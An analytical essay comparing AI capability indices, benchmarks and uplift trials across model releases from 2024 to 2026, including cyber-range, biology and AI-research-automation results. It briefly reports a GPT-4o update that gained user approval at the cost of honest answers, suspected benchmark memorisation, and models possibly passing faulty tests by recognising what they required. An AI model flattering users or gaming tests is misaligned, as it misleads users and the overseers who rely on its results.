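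Test results have improved much faster than these measures of finished output. One explanation is that tests exaggerate what models can do at work. Evidence from judged work partly supports this. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a benchmark's tests, and in October 2026 agents at OpenAI completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Slow adoption can't explain the failures at OpenAI, because its researchers were already using the agents for these tasks.

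The other explanation is that people have not yet arranged to use everything models can already do. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. The company they studied needed ten months to approach its target, even with no limit on what developers could spend on AI. But a delay alone does not prove that large gains will follow, because a technology that never became very useful would also show small early effects.

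Time alone does not seem to be enough to raise developers' gains from AI. Among the developers He and colleagues studied, the average gain was 1.32 times after three months of use, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine. If everyone were simply learning to use the tools over time, we would expect a steadier rise. The gain depended much more on how heavily a developer used AI. Developers who used AI also did not pull visibly further ahead of non-users after any of three major model releases, but so few non-users remained by then that the study could easily have missed an effect.

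The human work that limits releases can keep output low even if both explanations are wrong. In the simplified model above, the AI writes perfect code and everyone uses it, yet output rises by no more than 26%. Slow growth in releases is therefore weak evidence that the models lack ability, but rapid growth in useful output is much better evidence that they have it, if a study can rule out other causes.

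The obstacles should be smallest inside AI companies, which know their models best and can use them first. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these companies track how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes to computing instead of staff. If researchers spent less time writing code and more time checking it, that would be a sign that they were delegating real work, even before the company's output had risen.

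## Releases and periods in which the measures diverged

The table lists the main divergences since late 2024 and shows whether the measures disagreed about the order of models, the pace of progress or the level of ability.

| Release or period | What rose | What did not | Disagreement | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, from September 2024 | The pace of the ECI, time horizon and a mathematics index | The pace of WeirdML V2 scores | Pace | Training on verifiable tasks |
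| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Accuracy in predicting text | Capability index, which stayed below o1's | Order | Pretraining loss leaves out later training |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Arena rank of an experimental version | Arena rank of the released version | Order | Meta advertised one version and released another |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Approval from users who tried it | Honesty of its answers | Order | Training on short-term feedback |
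| GPT-5, August 2025 | ECI and time horizon, close to trend | Public enthusiasm | Pace | Earlier models had already brought most of the gain |
| SWE-bench Verified, six months to early 2026 | ECI | Best score on the benchmark, which hardly moved | Pace | Saturation, made worse by faulty tests |
| OpenAI's base models, from early 2026 | Pace of improvement in pretraining loss | Pace of the ECI | Pace | Unresolved |
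| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AECI, well above trend | Estimated ECI, only slightly above trend | Pace | A new size of model, and a different trend line |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, by a wide margin | ECI, by a point or two | Level | Uneven gains across fields |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ECI, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath | Artificial Analysis's index, until a new version | Order | Choice of tests |
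| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | ECI, on which they are almost level | Astra's results on office tasks, 17 points lower | Order | Uneven gains, and a small set of tasks |

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. By April 2026 enough later models had appeared for Epoch AI to test whether progress had sped up. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics scores, and an index of WeirdML V2 scores.

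Acceleration is hard to judge by eye, because a flexible curve can bend to fit past scores even when the bend is due to chance. Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit. The simplest was a straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a finite date. Others included an exponential, a line with at most one bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

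Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting by using only earlier models' scores to make each prediction. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later models. It then added the next model, refitted every curve and predicted again, repeating this through the rest of the series.

Epoch AI measured each curve's error as the square root of its average squared miss. Suppose that a curve predicts scores of 140, 142 and 145, and the models actually score 141, 145 and 146. The misses are 1, 3 and 1, so the error is

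√((1² + 3² + 1²) / 3) = 1.9 points

Squaring the errors makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead, so it could not later pick whichever period favoured a particular curve.

Across the three measures other than WeirdML, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI updated the ECI lines using data from September 2026. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the updated line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. This initial jump of nearly five points equals about nine months of progress at the older rate.

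The finding of acceleration does not depend much on which models are counted. Epoch AI repeated the test using only models that set a record, only the main numbered releases from three companies, and daily values that keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress. It found acceleration each time. But when it dropped single models from the data, several other accelerating curves sometimes fit better than the one it had ranked first, so it could not determine a growth rate. This matters for forecasts because a steeper straight line and an exponential can fit the same two years about equally well and then diverge quickly.

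The test also has some hindsight built in. No reasoning models existed in June 2024 to fit a line to, and Epoch AI chose to split the data at that point after reasoning models had proved important. Cross-validation guards against fitting noise but doesn't correct for choosing the split with hindsight. The curve whose breakpoint was estimated from the data was a fairer comparison in this respect, and it predicted less well.

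A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that the cause is the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools. If so, relaxing them should help recent models more than older ones, which a tester could check directly. The weaker alternative is that WeirdML scores did start to rise faster and the test missed it. Epoch AI had so little data from before reasoning models that it could not begin its predictions until January 2025, four months after the change it was looking for.

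### GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, disappointed many users and commentators, and some took it as a sign that progress was slowing. The capability measures gave little support to this view. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.0, and Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models passes through 150.07 on the day of its release. Part of this agreement arises because GPT-5 is one of the 13 models used to fit the line, but one model among 13 cannot shift the line much.

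GPT-5's time horizon also kept up with METR's long-run trend, but it fell short of the steeper trend for models since 2024. On METR's original tasks, the 50% horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 to 137 minutes for GPT-5 in 113 days. At that rate it would double every 197 days, slightly faster than the seven months METR had reported in March 2025. The trend since 2024 was a doubling every 109 days, and continuing from o3 at that pace would have given GPT-5 a horizon of 189 minutes.

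The name GPT-5 probably raised expectations. Measured by ECI, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 24 points, larger than the step of about 13 points from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in the meantime, and o3 already had an ECI of 147. Anyone who switched from o3 to GPT-5 in August therefore gained only 3 points, while someone who switched straight from GPT-4 gained all 24.

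Users also judged GPT-5 on how well it conversed, which the ECI does not measure. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scores slightly above GPT-5 on Arena's text leaderboard, although the versions of GPT-4o that Epoch AI has rated score about 20 points below GPT-5 on the ECI. Someone who mainly wanted to chat could reasonably have found GPT-5 no better than what it replaced.

The index gave the sceptics slightly more support later that autumn. In October the record was 150.3, held by GPT-5 Pro. This was about two points below the trend line, but still just inside the 90% range that Epoch AI's trend gives for a new record. The record had hardly moved for a little over three months when Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 in November. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1 in December, which put the record back on the trend line.

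### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with a chart of AECI scores that showed the model far above the line through its predecessors. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published in May, estimates the lead at five to seven months of progress.

Anthropic also estimated that its progress became 1.9 times as fast if the trend line bends at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it bends at Claude Opus 4.6. The second figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which came only two months after Opus 4.6, so any jump between the two models produces a very steep line.

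The lead looks much smaller on the public index. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, so *How good is Mythos?* estimated its ECI from the scores Anthropic had published, using Epoch AI's code. The first estimate was 160.4, or one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro and adding some missing benchmarks raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. Converting the AECI score directly to ECI gave 161.

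The two indices use different tests, but the choice of trend line probably matters more. Anthropic's line runs through its own models, and the ECI line runs through the best models from any company. Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155.0, and by March OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6. About two-thirds of the increase from Opus 4.6 to the lower estimate for Mythos Preview therefore only brought Anthropic level with OpenAI. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, whose ECI of 161.7 is slightly above every estimate for Mythos Preview.

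The choice of release date also affects the comparison. *How good is Mythos?* dates Mythos Preview from its announcement but other models from the day the public could use them. By 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, Epoch AI's trend line had reached 162.0. If Mythos Preview were dated from that day, all three estimates would put it slightly below trend.

Some individual scores rose sharply but were not far ahead of trend. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The previous record was 46.4%, but scores had been rising so fast that the new one was only about 1.2 months ahead of trend. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified was ten months ahead, because scores on that benchmark had barely moved for nearly a year.

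Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified deserves some suspicion, because OpenAI had found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that failed all the faulty tasks could score at most about 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of them. Anthropic concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for the model's gains on this family of benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* finds that conclusion hard to reconcile with the faults.

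Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend on SWE-Bench Pro, its best result among the benchmarks the analysis considers sound. SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to be less exposed to memorisation than SWE-bench Verified, but Anthropic's own detector gave it a higher median memorisation probability, 42% compared with 35%. Either the model's training data contained more of SWE-Bench Pro than anyone expected, or the detector is unreliable and can't be used to rule out memorisation on SWE-bench Verified either.

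METR's measurement was too imprecise to show how large the jump was. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes the previous November. If the horizon had doubled every 89 days from there, METR's rate for models since 2024, it would have reached about 15 hours by the Mythos announcement. Doubling every 131 days would have given about 11 hours. A model five months ahead of the faster trend would have a horizon of about 49 hours. All three figures fall inside METR's interval, so the result is consistent with both ordinary progress and the jump on Anthropic's chart.

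Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6, which had been gaining 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, within the usual error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Anthropic's progress had therefore jumped ahead by about five months if judged by Mythos Preview, but had stayed on trend if judged by Opus 4.7.

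The most likely explanation is that the two models belong to different classes. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* describes the Mythos class as above Opus. When a company introduces a more expensive class, its best score can jump even if its methods aren't improving any faster. Opus 4.7 better shows how fast models improve within a class, although Anthropic may have finished most of the work on it before Mythos Preview could help.

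Later results conflict on whether the jump was a single step. The ECI of the best public models stayed close to its existing line through June. Kaplan's AECI figures rise by 16 points from Fable 5 in June to an internal model in November, much faster than 13.6 points a year. But those figures include models the public cannot use, and AECI tends to spread the strongest models further apart than the ECI does.

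### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it led GPT-5.5 Pro slightly on the ECI and by a very large margin on SWE-Bench Pro. LeoDex reported an ECI score of 161, two points ahead, and a SWE-Bench Pro score of 80.3% against 58.6%. The LeoDex article attributes the 58.6% to GPT-5.5 Pro in one place and to plain GPT-5.5 in another. By September, refitting had raised both models' ECI scores and cut the gap between them to 0.8 points.

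Under the ECI's formula, a lead of g index points multiplies the odds of solving a benchmark task by e^(αg), where α is the benchmark's slope. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5's odds were about 4.1 to 1 and its rival's were 1.4 to 1, a ratio of 2.9. That ratio would correspond to a lead of 5 points if SWE-Bench Pro had ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, or 13 points if it had WeirdML's slope of 0.08. The actual lead of one or two points is too small to explain the SWE-Bench Pro result, most of which must come from something more specific than general ability.

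Part of the divergence is due to Claude's usual strength in software, which Epoch AI had documented in May. According to *How good is Mythos?*, the general index's benchmarks did not include SWE-Bench Pro in May. If they were still the same, the index could not have reflected the SWE-Bench Pro result in any case.

Part of the difference may come from the benchmark, since OpenAI later judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. If correct fixes always failed those tasks, no model could score above about 70% by programming well, yet Fable 5 scored ten points higher. Some of the broken tasks may still have been passable, or the model may have recognised what their tests required. Its rival scored 58.6%, which is below that limit and needs no such explanation.

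Other software tests show Fable 5 closer to OpenAI's models. In tables that OpenAI published in September, Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol, released a month after it, by 53.5% to 47.5% on the main part of FrontierCode and by 44.5% to 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It trailed Sol by 69.9% to 72.7% on DeepSWE. Sol is stronger than GPT-5.5, so Fable 5's leads over Sol should be somewhat smaller than 22 points, but the fact that it trailed on DeepSWE suggests that SWE-Bench Pro suited it unusually well.

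Fable 5 also did well in mathematics, leading the rankings on a second version of FrontierMath that came out at about the same time, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The old description of Claude as good at code and weak at mathematics was already a poor guide to this model. The SWE-Bench Pro gap was still more relevant than the ECI to someone choosing a model to repair software, provided the repairs resembled the benchmark's. The ECI, which showed no leap in June, was the better measure of progress in AI generally.

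### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as a new generation, and ARC Prize called it a step change, but its ECI score was close to the existing trend. Lee gives it a score of 166, the highest at the time, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's trend line for the earlier reasoning models, extended to the announcement date, reaches 165.3.

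The gains were largest in mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, up from 83.0% for Sol, and set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index. It scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

OpenAI nevertheless presented Astra as the best model for software engineering, and the results it published support that claim over Fable 5.1. Astra led by 74.1% to 67.4% on DeepSWE and by about two points on both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the main part of FrontierCode. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction, similar to one it uses in Codex, to write clean code and no unnecessary test files. The software index uses different benchmarks from these. It also uses fewer benchmarks than the general index, where leading models typically have a margin of error of about three points either way. Astra's three-point deficit on the software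 index is therefore weak evidence that it was worse at programming.

#### Artificial Analysis's two verdicts

Two versions of the same Artificial Analysis index disagreed about Astra. On launch day, Astra and Sol both scored 61, five points behind Fable 5.1, and Astra also trailed Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 (Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison, 2026). Six days later, Artificial Analysis reported Astra tied for first place and six points ahead of Sol.

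Artificial Analysis had replaced the index twice in between. The table compares scores on version 4.1.1, taken from OpenAI's launch tables, with scores on version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 7 September.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
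| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

Every score fell because the new tests are harder, but Astra's fell the least. Astra overtook Opus 5, Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 within four days, although none of the models had changed.

The intermediate version, 4.2, appeared the day after the launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had saturated it, and added two tests of professional work, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. AA-Briefcase contains projects that would take people weeks and include thousands of source files. GDP.pdf has questions about long documents, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. Version 4.2 also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, to 40%. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to 4.

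Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder 4.0, and a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which sets tasks across simulated business software. Astra beat Sol by 19.2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which adds 1.9 points to its overall lead because the test has a weight of 10%. Its lead of about 9 points on AutomationBench-AA, which has a weight of 5%, adds 0.4. If the models had scored equally on the old tests, the two substitutions would explain the whole increase in Astra's overall lead from 4 points to 6.

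There are good reasons to prefer the newer version. A saturated test can't show improvement, and private tests are harder to train for. Astra also scores clearly higher than Sol on the ECI, which Artificial Analysis does not control. The timing is less satisfactory. Artificial Analysis says it had planned the changes for months and delayed them to keep the index stable during major launches, but it made them the day after a launch, when it already had Astra's results. Nothing suggests that it chose tests to favour Astra, but a reader who saw only the second result would not know how much the new tests had affected it.

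Its Coding Agent Index changed in a similar way. In version 1.4, Opus 5 scored 68.2, Astra 67.0 and Sol 65.1. In the results published on 9 September, Astra led Opus 5 by 2 points and Sol by 7.

### Causes that recur

Saturation kept Astra's improvement from showing in the older index. On GPQA Diamond, Astra scored 96.0% and Sol 94.6%, so no model could have beaten Sol by more than 5.4 points. Rankings near the top also mean little. Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 93.7%, though it was seven points behind Fable 5.1 on the index as a whole. FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 are now saturated too. Astra's scores leave later models at most 2.4 points to gain on the first and 0.1 on the second, so a chart of either will look almost flat after September 2026 even if models keep improving.

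A model can also improve unevenly, and the overall result then depends on which tests carry the most weight. Astra and Fable 5.1 tie in version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index, but the company found Fable 5.1 stronger on AA-Briefcase and scientific programming, and Astra stronger at the command line and in business software. OpenAI's tables show a similar split in academic work, with Fable 5.1 ahead by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and Astra ahead by 64.6% to 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. Any one of these results is more useful than the tie for choosing between the two models.

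Models trained on verifiable tasks improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. This is the most likely reason Epoch AI found such clear acceleration in mathematics and programming after 2024. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found that Astra met more of the requirements than Sol and analysed the material better, but presented its work less well than Sol, which still led all models on presentation. A similar effect of training may explain this, since requirements are easier to check automatically than presentation. However, Artificial Analysis doesn't attribute the pattern to training, and Astra also finished in fewer steps, which could account for it.

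Changes in test conditions affected ARC-AGI-3 scores the most. The widely reported comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, but the two models used different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage made this mistake, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) had already explained in July why the harness matters so much. The standard harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarised the older material instead, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth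 as many output tokens. They put the average human tester at about 48%.

In a rough like-for-like comparison, Astra beat Sol by 55 points with the standard harness and by about 62 when both models could keep their reasoning, although Astra's score in the second case comes from a private set of games that may be harder than the public ones. Most of the 92-point difference in the headlines was therefore a real improvement, and the change of harness added the rest. According to ARC Prize, Astra also did better in the standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). A model that plans in its private reasoning may lose more when the harness discards those plans.

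Noise alone can explain some of the smaller disagreements. Fable 5.1 had an ECI of 164 in early autumn and 166 by late October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it had the same score as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Astra, the sole leader in September, was by then tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5. Refitting the index can therefore change a released model's score by as much as the model originally trailed the leader.

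The 90% interval for Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at the index's rate of 14 points a year. If two models each had an interval that wide and their errors were independent, a two-point lead would have about a 77% chance of being real, and a 0.8-point lead about a 61% chance. These chances may be somewhat higher, since models that take the same tests share some of their errors. Even so, Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI was always too uncertain to conflict with a test that put GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead.

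## How well each measure tracks dangerous capabilities and the ability to oversee models

The measures compared so far describe general ability, but developers base their precautions on a few specific abilities. The most closely watched are the abilities to attack computer systems, help make biological weapons and automate AI research. Another concern is whether people can still oversee a model if they can't read its reasoning, or if it behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Testers can examine each of these directly, though some of the tests take months. A general measure would be a useful early warning if it rose when the dangerous ability did.

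### Cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses two kinds of cybersecurity test. In the narrower kind, a model has to exploit weaknesses in a system to retrieve hidden data. In the broader kind, called a cyber range, it has to work its way through a simulated company network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 10 hours or more.

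The number of steps a model completes on this range gives an earlier warning than the number of attacks it finishes. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 in its best attempt. The number of finished attacks can rise sharply after a small improvement at each step. A model with a 90% chance of passing each step, independently of the others, would complete all 32 in about 3% of attempts. At 96% per step, it would complete them all in about 27%.

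The general index was a fair guide to the result, although it contains almost no cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose Pro version has about the same ECI as the estimates for Mythos Preview, completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts. The two models also scored similarly on the CyberGym cybersecurity benchmark, with 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. METR's time horizon was also informative. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete a 10-hour task about 60% of the time. Mythos Preview completed the range in only 3 of 10 attempts, but ten attempts are too few to show that the 60% estimate is wrong.

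Preference rankings did not reflect the increase in dangerous capabilities. Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, is one rating point above Opus 4.6 on Arena's text leaderboard.

Combining cyber tests into one index doesn't show which skill improved, and can hide a large gain in one skill behind ordinary gains in others. *How good is Mythos?* pooled several cyber tests and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end of its range. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found its practical gain in discovering them unclear. Defenders need to know which skill improved, because easier exploitation makes every known but unrepaired flaw more dangerous, even if nobody finds new ones faster.

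The direct tests also have limits. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. No model had completed Cooling Tower, a harder range. Results also depend on how much the tester spends. For an attacker with little money, the relevant comparison is how far each model gets on the same budget. GPT-5.5 might get further than Mythos Preview because it cost four to five times less per token.

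OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework's 2025 version reserves that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra's ECI was within a point of the existing trend, so a general index can rise at its usual pace while a model crosses its developer's most serious threshold. Predicting the crossing from the index would require knowing which score corresponds to the threshold, and only direct tests can establish that. Direct tests also saturate, and Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench does not show how it would do on a harder test.

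### Biology

Models overtook many specialists on written biology tests in 2025. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) covers practical problems that arise in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Anyone relying on benchmarks would have concluded that a chatbot could substitute for an expert adviser.

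An uplift trial directly measures how much better people do a job with a model than without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use language models, and the rest had only the internet. The tasks together represented a workflow used in virus research. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

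The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The interval around that estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have modestly hindered people or substantially helped them.

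Written tests and the trial differ because laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. A model can describe a procedure correctly to someone who then carries it out badly. Novices may also not know what to ask. Both problems would hinder a trained biologist less, so the trial provides little evidence about how much a model could help an expert. This matters for Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, which now concerns only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

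Uplift trials give the most relevant evidence about biological risk, but they usually test models that the leading companies have replaced by the time the results appear. The trial tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an ECI of 150, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 thirteen months later. A general index can show that a trial's result may be out of date because newer models are much stronger than the ones it tested, but it cannot predict what a new trial would find.

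### Automating AI research

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could outpace people's ability to prepare for it. The best outside evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

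METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

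Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

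The table compares the figures that people have cited for Anthropic's acceleration. They measure different things and use different baselines.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Pace of the capability index when other developers' models are included |
| About 1.7-fold | Pace of the AECI, before the latest internal models |
| 1.9-fold | Pace of the AECI since October 2025, with internal models |
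| 4-fold | Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain |
| 8-fold | Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 |
| About 12-fold | Staff's informal estimates of the gain from internal models |

#### The index behind the estimate

The public part of METR's case rests mainly on the AECI, so it has the weaknesses of a capability index. METR's 95% interval for the 1.9-fold figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Using the ECI for these models would also show less acceleration. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AECI rose by 10.5 points and the ECI by 11.8. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5, the AECI rose by 29.4 points and the ECI by 20.7.

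Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case comparing Anthropic with its competitors would understate its progress.

Access to unreleased models also changes how progress appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that reading hard to defend. Measures that rely on public models, including METR's own November time horizons, could not have shown this.

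A small difference in the estimate matters a lot because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too uncertain to settle whether the company has reached a factor of two.

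In a public document in August, Anthropic said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

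#### Why more code is weak evidence of faster research

Writing code is only part of research. If it takes 40% of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times as fast, a project that took 100 hours takes 65, because the other 60 hours of work don't change. Research is then only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic warns that its eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality.

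The figure is still somewhat informative. Kwa (2026), of METR, applied several standard economic models to it and found that researchers' effective output must have more than doubled. This assumes that new code is, line for line, as good and as concise as code written before 2025. If agents use two lines where a person would have used one, the eightfold increase shrinks to fourfold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

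Hours of agent work are weaker evidence still, because failed attempts count as much as successful ones. Several agents may also be testing variants of the same poor idea. Even useful agents need computing power for their experiments, and when it is scarce, adding agents may only make them wait longer for it.

People's estimates of their own gains depend heavily on the question. In METR's May survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain strictly, as equivalent to every employee doing everything four times as fast without AI, and considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing a gain that large.

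#### From faster researchers to faster progress

Large gains in labour could nonetheless be compatible with a mere doubling of progress. Cotra reasons that a model's capability depends on training compute as well as better methods. If training compute grows at its old rate, better methods must arrive two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

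pace of better methods = √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on its earlier trend, doubling this pace requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the necessary gain is now about tenfold. Some of Anthropic's staff report a gain of about this size, but this is only weak support for the guess, because the calculation starts from METR's uncertain estimate and the staff's reports are informal.

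In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) challenges the assumption about experimental compute, arguing that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. METR ruled out growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a formula that weights labour at 0.55 and experimental compute at 0.45, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. However, if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI would still be an indirect cause of the rest.

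#### When the index misses the change

Anthropic's August risk report describes an internal-only model, Model 2, that was better at research than its index score suggests. It was 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress at the usual rate. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic had not given Model 2 the general skills that raise a public model's index, because it needed the model only for internal work.

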